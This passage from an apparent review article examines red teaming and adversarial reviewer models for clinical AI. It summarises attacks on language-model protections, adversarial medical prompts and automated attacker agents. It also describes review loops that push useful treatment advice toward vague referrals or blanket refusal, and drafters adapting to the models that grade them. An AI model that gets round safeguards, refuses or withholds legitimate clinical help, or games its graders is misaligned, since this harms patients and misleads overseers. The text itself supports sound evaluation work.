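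Like Pan and colleagues, other researchers often test models with questions that few people would ask. In *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 studies that tested whether medical language models hold up under altered or misleading input. (Yu Chang, the lead author, had no part in the ChatGPT exercise.) They asked whether a practising clinician could plausibly put the question or task to a model during routine work. Eleven studies clearly met that standard, nineteen didn't, and three mixed plausible and implausible tests.

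In 15 of the 19 implausible studies, the problem was deception, such as telling the model to defend an answer the tester knew was wrong. Three studies used input that no clinic would produce, including notes with key medical terms blanked out. The remaining study swapped a patient's sex partway through the test.

The reviewers classed two automated searches as implausible. One was an earlier preprint of DAS, which relied on multiple-choice questions and, by the reviewers' account, involved no clinical experts. The journal version added the open-ended cases and the physicians' checks. The other was *MedFuzz* (2024), in which Ness and colleagues used adversarial prompts to test how well models answer medical questions, also without experts. The reviewers classed as plausible the 2024 healthcare workshop run by Balazadeh and colleagues, where clinicians tried out tasks from their own daily work.

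Experts helped, but they didn't guarantee realism. Eight of the 19 studies that involved experts were plausible, against 3 of the 14 that didn't.

The reviewers' standard is debatable. They counted a study of how small talk affects ChatGPT's medical advice as intentional misrepresentation, though patients often make small talk. They also rated an earlier study of their own as plausible. Another team might get a somewhat different figure from 33 per cent, but would probably still find that most of this research looks for the worst case.

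Worst-case tests and everyday tests measure different things. Li, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Green Shielding* that most chatbot users aren't trying to break the chatbot, so researchers should also study how ordinary differences in wording affect its answers. In a pilot study, when they gave GPT-4.1-mini diagnostic exam questions without the answer options, its accuracy on MedQA fell by more than a fifth. Adding a sentence expressing anxiety, or rewriting the case in the patient's voice, had a smaller but noticeable effect.

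Rewriting real patients' questions as neutral medical descriptions made the models' lists of possible diagnoses shorter and more plausible, but the lists also left out more of the likely and the dangerous conditions. A hospital might well rewrite patients' messages this way before passing them to a model, so these omissions could occur without an adversary. An agent told to find the most damaging message would have little reason to test this kind of rewriting.

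### What direct comparisons show

The largest direct comparison of automated and manual attacks comes from Crucible, a website where anyone can try to get past the protections on a language model. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), who work for the company behind the site, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. Users who automated any of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5 per cent of the time, compared with 47.6 per cent for those who worked entirely by hand.

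Automation helped mainly by making many more attempts possible. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8 for manual sessions. One script succeeded on its 614th attempt, long after most people would have given up.

When people working by hand solved a challenge, their median time was 1.5 minutes, against 11.6 minutes with automation, so they were nearly eight times as fast. (The paper gives the ratio as 5.2, which doesn't match its medians.) People working by hand also had the higher success rate on 5 of the 30 challenges, though very few users had automated some of those. Mulla and colleagues conclude that automation suits methodical searching, but in their data, people working by hand solved challenges of that type about 13 minutes sooner.

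We can learn little about adversarial agents from these results, because "automated" here mostly means that a user ran a script and still chose the strategy. Users who write scripts are probably also more skilled and more determined than those who don't. The session labelling adds to the problem. Its first rule classed any session with ten or fewer requests as manual, so people who gave up after three messages counted against human testers.

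Mulla and colleagues recommend that people think up the attacks and programs carry them out. Their figures don't clearly support this. Users who mixed manual and automated sessions solved 63.1 per cent of their challenges, while those who only automated solved 76.9 per cent. But some users may have started mixing methods because a challenge was hard, so the figures don't disprove the advice either.

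*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a paper on breaking the defences of language models, explains why it is hard to compare human and automated attackers. Open competitions attract beginners as well as experts, so the average human result understates what a good tester can do. Counting attempts puts programs at a disadvantage, because they may make thousands and still finish sooner. A fairer measure for a hospital would be the number of serious, distinct faults found for a given sum of money, including the cost of clinicians' time spent checking them.

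### Where agents and people differ

Automated agents can run far more tests than people can. DAS scored more than 100,000 small tasks, while the people in the ChatGPT exercise produced 376 prompts. Volume also helps after a fault is found, because an agent can quickly write many variations of the message that exposed it. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a technical report on that family of models, says automated red teaming shortened the time between finding a problem and fixing it. Google uses automated red teaming alongside human teams.

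Whether agents find new kinds of failure depends on how much freedom they have. Pan and colleagues restrict their agent to six alterations, which keeps the tests valid but stops it from finding other kinds of failure. They acknowledge that developers could train models to withstand those alterations. A clinician at a workshop isn't limited to a list and can bring in an X-ray or an odd referral from last week. An agent with more freedom might do the same, but someone would have to check whether the tests it invented made medical sense. If it also has tools that reach outside the test system, it needs firm limits on which systems it may access.

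Clinical knowledge is harder to automate than persistence. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes an attacker that can pursue goals that were not in its training, as long as someone states them in plain language. The researchers say they would have preferred human evaluation, but they used automated scoring because judging whether some answers were harmful would have required specialists. A hospital would face the same difficulty if its agent reported 300 suspect drug recommendations overnight, since a pharmacist would have to review them to determine which were actual faults.

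Agents also depend more heavily on the judge. A human tester who gets a strange answer can decide immediately whether it matters, and a judge's later mistake affects only the final count. In an automated loop, the judge's verdicts also determine when the search stops. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 1 per cent of good answers. If its mistakes are independent, an agent that makes 500 attempts on a faultless chatbot has a more than 99 per cent chance of reporting at least one false failure (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993). An overly lenient judge can cause the agent to miss a real fault.

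In Google's set-up, versions of Gemini act as attacker, target and judge. If all of them make the same error about a drug, the testing may never expose it.

People still have to read disturbing material when red teaming is automated. Feffer and colleagues used a model for the grading, but they also read a selection of the results, including accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm.

A hospital would probably do best to have clinicians write realistic cases, have an agent vary them, and then have clinicians review a sample of both the failures and the passes. Reviewing passes matters because they include any failures the judge missed, which would otherwise go unnoticed.

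### Agents as clinical security auditors

Some red-team work follows a written procedure and needs little invention. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) tested whether agents could do this kind of work. Each agent received a model that predicted either breast cancer or death in intensive care, along with patient data and written instructions. The agent had to write and run four tests, combine the results into a score out of 100 and submit a report, using no more than 40 commands.

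The tests measured how far the model's accuracy fell when its input changed slightly (weighted 35 per cent), whether an outsider could tell whose records it was trained on (25 per cent), whether its stated probabilities matched real outcomes (20 per cent), and how much a patient's data had to change before the prediction flipped (20 per cent).

Eniolade ran 54 audits, 18 with each of three agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 completed all of theirs within the permitted margin of error. The older GPT-4o did so in 11 of its 18. It ended five sessions without writing a report and submitted an empty file in another. In the remaining failure, it measured all four parts acceptably but combined them into a score of 34.84 instead of the reference answer of 56.84, an error that a hospital could not have detected from the total alone.

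All 54 audits cost about $47 in fees to the model companies, and Claude could work through the six versions of the task in roughly 25 minutes. Eniolade contrasts this with the weeks a manual audit would take, but the study included no human auditors, so it doesn't show that agents are as good as people or how much time they save.

The task was also easier than a real audit. The instructions outlined the code for every test, so the agents were carrying out an expert's plan. The targets were small statistical models for tables of numbers, which are far simpler to test than a chatbot. Eniolade also devised the scoring system, and no independent reviewers have yet examined it.

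A clean report can be hard to interpret. In one of the results, the models built to resist attack got a perfect score on the test of small input changes. Eniolade points out that the models may have been robust or the test may have been too weak to make them fail, and the audit doesn't show which. A hospital could reduce that doubt by planting a known fault in a copy of its system and checking whether the agent finds it.

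## How an adversarial reviewer checks a clinical recommendation

The designers of an adversarial reviewer choose what it can read, how readily it should object and what an objection must contain. They also choose who decides whether an objection is right and what happens to the draft recommendation afterwards.

### A constructed case: warfarin and an antibiotic

The patient in this example is invented. She is 86 and takes warfarin, a drug that slows clotting, because an irregular heartbeat puts her at risk of a stroke. Her last INR, a blood test that rises as clotting slows, was 2.4, which is where her doctor wants it. She now has a bladder infection without fever, and she has no allergies. A model drafts this advice for her doctor:

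> Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, one double-strength tablet twice a day for five days. No other changes needed.

Doctors often use this antibiotic for bladder infections, but it strengthens the effect of warfarin and can cause serious bleeding. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026), a framework for reviewing the failures of clinical AI, includes almost the same mistake in an example about a 72-year-old. It lists gut bleeding and hospitalization among the possible harms.

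A useless objection to the draft might read:

> Antibiotics can cause side effects and may interact with other medicines in older patients. The draft does not discuss all the risks. Specialist advice may be worth considering.

All of this is true, and it would be equally true of almost any antibiotic prescription for an 86-year-old. The doctor can't tell what to change, and the reviewer could have written it without opening the record. A useful objection is more specific:

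| Part of the objection | Content |
|---|---|
| Action challenged | Starting trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole with no other changes |
| Evidence from the record | She takes warfarin, and her last INR was 2.4 |
| Evidence about the drug | The antibiotic strengthens warfarin's effect, according to the hospital's drug reference |
| Likely harm | Serious bleeding |
| Change requested | Use an antibiotic that affects warfarin less, and check her INR |
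| What would answer the objection | Proof that she no longer takes warfarin |

The drafter then revises its advice:

> Do not start trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, because she takes warfarin. Use nitrofurantoin instead if her kidney function allows it. Continue warfarin and check her INR during the course.

*AI Morbidity and Mortality* suggests two alternative antibiotics, nitrofurantoin and fosfomycin, but sometimes there may be no good alternative. *Lessons Learned from Evaluation of LLM based Multi-agents in Safer Therapy Recommendation* (2025) describes a 67-year-old on warfarin whose doctors had already prescribed trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The preferred plan was either to switch antibiotics or to cut the warfarin dose by 10 to 20 per cent and start INR checks three to five days into the course. A reviewer that always rejected the combination would therefore be wrong about some patients.

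### What the reviewer reads

The reviewer needs the patient's record as well as the question and the draft recommendation, because a useful objection can depend on which medicines the patient takes. It also needs a reliable source on drugs and treatments, because a model may remember them wrongly. *MedGuardBench* (2026), a set of test cases for models that screen medical advice, gives the reviewer a patient profile, the doctor's diagnosis and prescription, and a short account of the situation. In one case, a 72-year-old man's ordinary dose of warfarin looks unremarkable unless the reviewer knows that he also takes 325 mg of aspirin a day.

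It is less clear whether the reviewer should see the drafter's reasoning. If the drafter wrote "no interacting medicines", the reviewer would know which claim to check. In the red-team experiments by Kang and colleagues, critics helped less when the researchers deleted the target's reasoning. But a fluent argument for a wrong answer might also persuade the reviewer. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tests this by comparing how often models switched from a correct diagnosis after receiving a wrong suggestion, with or without a supporting rationale.

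*Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (2026) leaves for future research whether fact-checking agents work better when they receive earlier agents' claims, sources or outputs. Until this is known, a cautious design would have the reviewer write down its objections before it reads the drafter's reasoning.

### Every flaw, or specific counter-evidence

A reviewer's instructions affect how readily it objects. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) gives a red-team prompt that tells a model to find every flaw and to be "adversarial, creative, and thorough", with no option to report that the work is sound. This does little harm before launch, because people can discard the weak findings. During use, a reviewer that followed the same prompt would have to object to every draft. It might miss few errors, but if 2 per cent of drafts were faulty, a doctor would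 have to dismiss about 49 objections for every justified one, and probably wouldn't read them all carefully.

*Thinking Like a Clinician* (2026) describes a "Devil Agent" that can't concede. It debates an "Angel Agent" about each possible diagnosis, and must answer the Angel by pointing out over-reaction and repeating that the finding lacks significance. The Devil is meant to clear away incidental findings, while the Angel protects serious conditions from early dismissal. Because the Devil always objects, its objections are not evidence that a diagnosis is wrong. They could also lead to missed diagnoses if the Angel argues badly.

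In *One Panel Does Not Fit All*, Lu, Lin and Zhang (2026) tested a devil's advocate that must try to challenge every proposed diagnosis and vote to keep any it can't challenge. It may vote to remove a diagnosis only if it has "a specific counterargument grounded in the clinical note".

That condition should reduce false alarms, because a general worry no longer counts as an objection, but it probably also increases misses. If nobody tested a patient's kidneys, the note may contain no line for the reviewer to quote. The warfarin case would also be difficult, because the record lists the drug but not the fact that the antibiotic strengthens its effect. For prescriptions, the prompt would have to let the reviewer combine a fact from the record with one from a drug reference.

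Lu and colleagues also used a prompt that puts the burden of proof on the diagnosis. Several agents voted independently, with instructions to remove any diagnosis whose evidence was "absent or weak". A reviewer with this instruction should catch more unsupported diagnoses, but it will also delete more correct ones that are thinly documented.

The researchers tested these methods on 2,000 patient records from one US hospital. They hid the final diagnoses and gave each model a list of 6 to 12 candidates, of which one to three were correct. The table gives the share of records for which each method chose exactly the right set.

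| Model | One model, no review | Devil's advocate | Vote to remove weak evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 44.3% | 57.2% | 66.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.6% | 65.5% | 58.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 60.5% | 47.5% | 58.6% |

The devil's advocate prompt raised the score by about 13 points on Llama and 16 on Gemma but lowered it by 13 on GPT-OSS. A hospital therefore can't choose a prompt just by reading it and has to test it on the model it plans to use.

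These results don't establish how each prompt affects misses and false alarms. Lu and colleagues didn't report the two separately for the methods in the table, and they didn't test a prompt that asks for every flaw. The methods also differ in the number of agents, so prompt wording can't explain the whole gap between them.

### Weighing the objection

A reviewer model's objections can be wrong. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an audit of 606 cases in which an automated checker had rejected a claim after comparing it with European heart guidelines. The claim contradicted the guidelines in 284 cases, but in 235 it agreed with them, so a drafter that accepted every objection would have changed 235 claims that already matched the guidelines.

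A structured objection can make such mistakes easier to spot. In *MedGuardBench*, the reviewer must first state the central safety question, then the relevant facts about the drug and dose, then how they apply to this patient. It goes through a fixed list of risks and gives evidence from the case for each before reaching a verdict. A pharmacist could follow these steps and find the one that went wrong. However, the advice counts as safe only if the reviewer clears every category of risk, so one mistaken flag is enough to fail it.

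Someone still has to decide whether the objection is right. In the system Lu and colleagues designed, three models play specialists chosen for the case. Each votes to keep or refuse a diagnosis, or abstains, and quotes the note in support. If some vote to keep it and others to refuse it, another model plays the attending physician. It checks the quotations against the note, disregards claims it can't verify and makes the decision.

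In one example, two of the specialists rejected mastitis, an inflammation of the breast, because the patient had no abscess or signs of wider illness. The third pointed to redness and swelling. The model playing the physician correctly sided with the third, because an early case might not yet show an abscess or wider illness. The researchers picked this example to illustrate the method, so it doesn't show how often such a decision is right.

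A model used as judge can also be biased. *Consistent but Biased* (2026) gave the model that chaired a discussion of surgical cases different leadership styles. For one patient whose real doctors had delayed surgery, the autocratic chair decided to operate immediately in all three runs and the avoidant chair in none. A hospital that uses a model as judge should test it as carefully as it tests the reviewer.

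After the judge decides, the system can release the draft, revise it, block it or refer the case to a clinician. A revision should change the recommended action, because an added warning may have little effect. If the drafter only added "watch for bleeding" to its original advice, the 86-year-old would still take both drugs. For *MedRedFlag* (2026), physicians examined ten answers in which GPT-5 had addressed a patient's false assumption. In three, the correction took up no more than 5 per cent of the text, and the physicians found that corrections were often "drowned out" by the rest.

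Blocking the draft would protect her from the interaction but leave her infection untreated, so the case would have to go to someone who can treat her.

### When to stop

A review loop needs a rule for when to stop. The version below allows three checks and releases only drafts that the reviewer has seen.

```
draft = drafter(question, record)
open_objections = none

for check = 1 to 3:
    new_objections = reviewer(question, record, guidelines, draft)
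    upheld, unclear = judge(new_objections + open_objections,
                            draft, record, guidelines)

    if unclear is not empty:
        send the draft and objections to a clinician
        stop
    if upheld is empty:
        release the draft
        stop

    open_objections = upheld
    if check < 3:
        draft = drafter(question, record, draft, upheld)

block the draft and send the case to a clinician
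```

The list of open objections stops an error the reviewer has already noticed from passing a later check. Suppose instead that each round starts afresh, the drafter never fixes a particular error, and the reviewer has an 80 per cent chance of noticing it at each check. If the checks are independent, the error has a 49 per cent chance of passing at least one of three checks (1 − 0.8³) and a 67 per cent chance with five (1 − 0.8⁵). The real figures should be lower because the same reviewer will probably repeat many of its verdicts, but each extra round still gives a bad draft another chance to pass.

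### Three published designs

*Improving the Safety and Trustworthiness of Medical AI via Multi-Agent Evaluation Loops* (Ghafoor, Islam and colleagues, 2026) sends an answer back for revision until two models give it good enough scores. *CareGuardAI* (Nasarian, Neog and colleagues, 2026) adds a triage step before the model drafts anything. *Trust but Verify* (Osama, Amjad and colleagues, 2026) checks only whether regulators have acted against the recommended drug.

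| Design | What the reviewer looks for | Condition for release | If the draft keeps failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghafoor and colleagues | Breaches of medical ethics, and clinical risk | Ethics score of 2 or less out of 9, and risk of 2 or less out of 5 | Returns the answer after five rounds, marked as not having passed |
| Nasarian and colleagues | Clinical risk, and false or illogical statements | Both scores 2 or less out of 5 | Blocks the answer after three rounds of revision |
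| Osama and colleagues | A ban, withdrawal or safety alert | No such action found | Refuses to recommend a drug after three retries |

None of these reviewers receives the patient's full record. In the first two designs, the models that score a draft see only the question and the answer. Osama's auditor sees the drug's name, the condition and some search results. If the doctor's question didn't mention warfarin, none of the three could find out that the 86-year-old takes it.

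### The evaluation loop

Ghafoor and colleagues used either DeepSeek R1 or Med-PaLM, Google's medical model, to draft answers. Llama 3.1 scored each answer for breaches of the American Medical Association's nine principles, and Phi-4 scored its clinical risk. If either score was too high, the system turned the reasons for the score into a short revision plan, and the drafting model tried again.

The researchers tested the loop on 900 adversarial prompts, 100 for each principle. DeepSeek R1 met both thresholds within five rounds on 94.2 per cent of them. Its average ethics-violation score fell by 89.1 per cent, and 92.1 per cent of its riskier answers dropped to low risk. Med-PaLM did slightly worse on all three measures, at 91.8, 85.4 and 90.6 per cent.

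Language models produced all these scores. The two models that graded the final answers had also supplied the feedback, so a drafter could improve its score by adapting to what they rated highly. No clinician checked whether the revised answers were safer, and Ghafoor and colleagues say such checks are necessary.

The risk scale also gives better scores to answers with less medical content. Level 1 is information that nobody could act on, and level 4 covers diagnostic or treatment suggestions that could cause harm if followed. Level 5 covers answers about life-threatening emergencies, so on a literal reading it includes "call an ambulance now". Under the revision plan, the drafter has to avoid claims about diagnosis and treatment. That makes sense for hostile requests, but a doctor who asks which antibiotic to use needs a treatment suggestion. Every test prompt was adversarial, so the study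 can't show how often the loop would worsen a good answer to an ordinary question.

The stopping rule also has a gap. After a fifth failed check, the published procedure revises the answer once more and returns the new version without scoring it. The procedure marks this answer as not having passed, so the danger depends on whether the hospital's software acts on the mark.

Some of the reported numbers are inconsistent. The table of rounds counts all 900 DeepSeek prompts as if they had passed, although 52 never did. The average calculated from the table is also 2.1 rounds, but the paper reports 2.34.

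### CareGuardAI

CareGuardAI does much of its work before it drafts an answer. A small model sorts the patient's question into one of six risk categories and looks for signs of vulnerability, such as pregnancy or old age. If important facts are missing, it asks the patient multiple-choice questions. Fixed rules turn the result into instructions for GPT-4o-mini, which writes the draft. These instructions may forbid naming a drug or dose. Llama 3.1 then scores the draft for clinical risk and, separately, for false statements.

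The triage step alone reduced the share of unsafe answers to 466 adversarial patient questions from 19.7 to 2.8 per cent. Across three test sets, 98.7 to 99.8 per cent of the full system's answers met both release thresholds, compared with 60 to 86.7 per cent for GPT-4o-mini without the added safeguards. The system averaged 13.8 seconds per question.

At most 1.1 per cent of questions in these tests needed a revision, so the review loop hardly ran, and nearly all the improvement came from the questions and instructions at the start. This result is useful because asking about pregnancy before drafting is simpler than catching its omission later.

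It also means we know little about whether the loop can repair a bad draft. When the researchers removed the triage step on one test set, only 39 per cent of answers passed, and the system blocked the other 61 per cent without revising them. GPT-4o-mini with no safeguards had reached 60 per cent on the same set, and the paper doesn't explain why the figure was lower with reviewers added.

Nasarian and colleagues report that none of the answers scored as clinically safe contained false statements. This claim depends on the model that scores falsehood, which was far from perfect. In a test on 200 medical questions with known true and false answers, the model gave a false answer a higher risk score than a true one about 77 per cent of the time.

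One of the paper's examples looks like a false alarm. When a woman who was six months pregnant asked whether she could take aspirin, GPT-4o-mini told her to consult her healthcare provider. It added that low doses may help women at risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure, and that regular or high doses are usually inadvisable. The researchers classed this answer as a high-risk prescription. CareGuardAI's approved answer leaves out the pre-eclampsia advice and the distinction between doses, although the guidelines the researchers cite support low-dose aspirin for some high-risk women. The researchers acknowledge that the system may refer too many low-risk questions to clinicians.

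### The regulatory auditor

Osama and colleagues gave their reviewer a much smaller job. One model plays all the roles. It proposes a treatment and extracts the names of the drug and the condition. Then, as auditor, it searches the web for regulatory action against the drug and returns a verdict of safe or unsafe with a reason. If the verdict is unsafe, the drug goes on a list of drugs the model must avoid on its next attempt. Unlike the scores in Ghafoor's loop, this list carries over from one round to the next.

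The test had 103 multiple-choice questions, each with an answer that used to be correct but is now a drug that regulators have banned, withdrawn or given a severe warning. One is rofecoxib, a painkiller taken off the market in 2004 because of its risks to the heart. Adding the auditor cut the error rates of five models from 90–99 per cent to 36–41 per cent.

The paper summarises the fall in the error rate as about 53 per cent, but that figure matches only the smallest improvement, 53.4 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B. The average fall was 58 percentage points, or about 61 per cent of the original error rate.

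More than a third of the questions still ended in an error, even though the reviewer had only one fact to look up. This may be partly because 14 to 26 per cent of the individual steps failed. A language model still has to read and interpret the search results, although the paper calls the process deterministic. Checking a maintained list of withdrawn drugs would be more reliable.

The error rate is hard to interpret. Without the auditor, GPT-OSS-120B chose the banned drug on 76.7 per cent of questions, but its error rate was 94.2 per cent, so the scoring seems to count other definite answers as errors too. If some of those answers were safe alternatives, the researchers penalised what the retry loop was supposed to produce.

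The test also contained no questions whose correct answer was an acceptable drug, so it couldn't measure false alarms. A system that refused every question would have had an error rate of zero. Refusal isn't always the right response to a severe warning. Doctors prescribe warfarin despite its severe warning about bleeding because it prevents strokes.

### The warfarin draft under each design

Suppose the doctor's question does mention warfarin. The regulatory auditor would probably pass the dangerous draft, because regulators haven't banned either drug. Ghafoor's loop would probably stop it, since a harmful treatment suggestion belongs at level 4. But the corrected advice to use nitrofurantoin is also a treatment suggestion, and the loop could push it towards a vague instruction to consult a professional, which wouldn't help the doctor. CareGuardAI would have a similar problem, because its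 designers built it for patients.

A deterministic check, a coded rule that always gives the same result for the same input, could catch this interaction by looking up the two drugs in a table. Rules and models seem to work better together. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), a rule-based checker caught 71 per cent of planted faults, a majority vote of model judges caught 87 per cent, and the combination caught 97 per cent. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) reports serious errors in 16.7 per cent of tasks with rules alone and 13.2 per cent with a model checker added, though the margins of error overlap.

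The table could be enough to stop the 86-year-old's prescription, but the reviewer would still have to work out from her record which antibiotic she can take instead.

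## Whether review lowers clinical harm

Models graded most of the reviewers described above, including the evaluation loop by Ghafoor and colleagues, and a better grade from a model doesn't prove that patients are safer. Three larger studies come closer to measuring the effect on patients. In the first, which scored AI advice against specialists' ratings, review by a different model raised scores a little. In the second, which used simulated hospital visits, an optional critic didn't help. In the third, which took place in working clinics in Nairobi, clinicians with an AI reviewer made fewer errors, but their patients did not report feeling measurably better.

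### Choosing the control group

Suppose a hospital adds an adversarial reviewer and its chatbot's error rate falls. The instruction to look for faults may have made the difference. But a second model might have helped just as much if the hospital had simply asked it to improve the draft. It's also possible that the chatbot only needed more computation, in which case it could have checked its own work. A trial would need four versions of the system to separate these explanations:

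| Version | What happens after the first draft | What it adds to the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | Nothing | – |
| Self-review | The same model rereads and revises its draft | More computation |
| Neutral second model | A different model revises the draft | A different model |
| Adversarial second model | The different model revises the draft after an instruction to find its faults | Opposition |

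All four versions should work from the same patient record. Otherwise the reviewer might do better only because it had a blood result that the drafter never received. The last three versions should also use the same number of model calls.

To test whether opposition itself helps, a study should therefore compare an adversarial reviewer with a neutral second model. Comparing an adversarial reviewer with no reviewer can still help a hospital decide whether to install one, but it can't show whether a cheaper arrangement would work as well.

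### NOHARM: cases rated by specialists

The NOHARM benchmark measures how much harm could follow if a doctor acted on a model's advice exactly as written. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, started with 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which primary care doctors asked specialists for advice. They chose 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, and changed enough details that no one could identify the patients. The reviewing specialists made small changes to the recommendations or added missing facts in 61 per cent of cases, so the cases are realistic reconstructions that are somewhat tidier than the originals.

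For each of the 100 cases, eight language models suggested actions a doctor might take, both sensible and harmful. Physicians merged the duplicates and checked the rest, leaving 4,249 actions in total. Three board-certified physicians, at least two of them specialists in the field, then rated each action from 1 to 9.

A rating of 7 or more meant the doctor should take the action, so leaving it out was an error of omission. A rating of 3 or less meant the doctor shouldn't take it, so recommending it was an error of commission. Ratings of 4 to 6 marked uncertain choices. Ratings of 1 and 9 marked errors that could cause severe harm, and an error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. An automated grader then matched each model's advice to the list.

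The 2026 revision of the study focuses on 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm. Omissions made up more than 80 per cent of the severe errors. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37 per cent of cases, a higher rate than following any of the models.

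These percentages describe risk on a selected set of difficult cases, and no patient received the advice. The omission figure is probably too high, because the grader often counted an action as missing when the advice only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. Even so, a reviewer that checks only the statements in a draft will overlook a missing test. The warfarin draft contained a dangerous drug combination and also didn't tell the doctor to recheck the patient's INR.

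### Teams of models on NOHARM

Wu and colleagues tried three ways of adding review: a model revised its own draft, a second model revised the first model's draft, or one model combined several independent drafts. Each later model received everything the earlier ones had read and written. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

The researchers scored the results with a weighted version of F1, a common measure that combines precision and recall:

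F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision (P) is the share of recommended actions that specialists considered appropriate, and recall (R) is the share of appropriate actions that the advice included. Mild, moderate and severe harms count in the ratio 1 to 8 to 24. Advice with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 scores 0.72, so a model can't get a high score by making only a few safe suggestions.

Teams beat the best single model only when a strong model made the final revision. In the most informative comparison, the researchers kept the final model and the number of agents the same and changed only whether that model reviewed its own work or another model's. Scores were 2.6 percentage points higher on average when it reviewed another model's work, though the choice of final model had a larger effect.

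That comparison corresponds to the step from self-review to a neutral second model in the table above. It is fairly good evidence that using a different model helps more than extra computation alone, perhaps because models from different companies make partly different mistakes. But the gain is small, and some of it may not come from review. A weaker model that receives a stronger model's draft and leaves it unchanged will score higher than it would on its own, because the draft was better. Results for each pair of models, in each order, would show how often this happened.

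The experiment varied which model did the reviewing but not how hard the reviewer had to look for faults, so it can't show whether a more adversarial reviewer makes a difference.

An earlier version of the study, which called the drafter an "Advisor" and its reviewers "Guardians", reported an 8.0 per cent advantage for mixed teams over models working alone. That figure includes the effects of both extra computation and a different model, so the later figure of 2.6 points is a better estimate of the different model's effect. Neither figure measures how many fewer patients in a hundred would be harmed.

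The tools that search medical sources had the lowest rates of severe error. A hospital considering a reviewer should therefore also test whether giving the drafter better sources would reduce severe errors more.

### Doctors with an AI adviser

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised experiment with 101 US physicians, who each wrote plans for six of the cases. They could use ordinary references and internet searches but no AI for two cases, GPT-5.4 for another two, and anything they liked for the last two. Their plans scored higher when they had access to AI.

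When the physicians consulted GPT-5.4, they sent an average of only 1.8 messages per case, and they often left its useful suggestions out of their plans. If they had added all its recommendations, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians and GPT-5.4 as they had used it. This suggests that the physicians and the model made different mistakes.

The experiment has a sensible control group for testing whether an AI adviser helps more than ordinary references. It doesn't test review, because GPT-5.4 answered questions instead of criticising a finished plan. A test of review would require each physician to write a plan first. Some would then receive the model's objections, others its neutral second opinion, and the rest the same extra time to reread their own work.

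### A critic in simulated hospital visits

A written case gives a model most of the facts at once, whereas a doctor has to ask for them. Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026), in *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, simulated a consultation with two models. One played the patient, using facts from a real hospital record. The other played the doctor and could ask questions, examine the patient and order tests, whose results came from the same record. The doctor model had up to ten turns to reach a single diagnosis. The main test had 551 cases covering seven conditions, including appendicitis, pneumonia and a blood clot in the lung.

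In one version, Zhang and colleagues added a critic built on MedGemma, a medical model. They describe it as an automated devil's advocate. The doctor model could choose to send the critic its list of possible diagnoses before submitting an answer, and the critic would point out weaknesses in the list and any dangerous alternatives.

The doctor model reached the right diagnosis in 87.1 per cent of cases with the critic available and 88.4 per cent without it. The difference, about seven cases in 551, is weak evidence that the critic did any damage, but it counts against the idea that adding one reliably helps. Pneumonia was a partial exception. The researchers left the critic out of their remaining experiments.

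This was still a weak test of opposition. Consultation was optional, so the result depends on how often the doctor model consulted the critic as well as on how good the criticism was. The critic also worked from a list of diagnoses instead of the patient's record. Finally, the score counted only the final diagnosis. If the critic had led the doctor model to rule out a clot before diagnosing pneumonia, a real patient might have been safer, but the score would have stayed the same.

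A better experiment would require consultation and give the critic the full record. In the control group, MedGemma would read the same material and offer its own opinion, without an instruction to attack the list. In another group, the doctor model would receive only a fixed message asking it to reconsider, to measure the effect of a second look alone.

### What repeated runs achieved without a critic

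Zhang and colleagues had more success with extra computation. They ran every case five times and measured how similar the five diagnoses were, on a scale from 0 to 1. In 272 of the 551 cases the score was at least 0.90, and all but three of those diagnoses (98.9 per cent) were correct. A hospital using this threshold would send the other 279 cases, which contained 49 errors, to a clinician.

The method doesn't correct any diagnosis, and clinicians still have to do half the work. It also uses about five times as much computation as a single run. On a harder set of published case reports, the best result was 89.9 per cent accuracy on the 32 per cent of cases that met a threshold slightly below 0.90, so a hospital couldn't simply copy the 0.90 rule.

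Repeated runs of the diagnostic model are a demanding control for any critic that helps decide which cases a clinician should see. Given the same computing budget, the critic's objections should identify wrong diagnoses better than disagreement among the repeated runs does. If they don't, the hospital doesn't need the critic to choose those cases.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

The third study involved real patients. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where most of the clinicians are clinical officers with three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Its review tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during the visit, so the model is reviewing a person's work rather than another model's.

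When the clinician finishes a section of the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, AI Consult reads the notes so far and a summary of local guidelines. It returns green for no concern, yellow for a moderate concern, or red for a serious one. The clinician may choose whether to open a yellow alert. A red alert appears as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. It gives a reason and suggests an action, but the clinician makes the decision.

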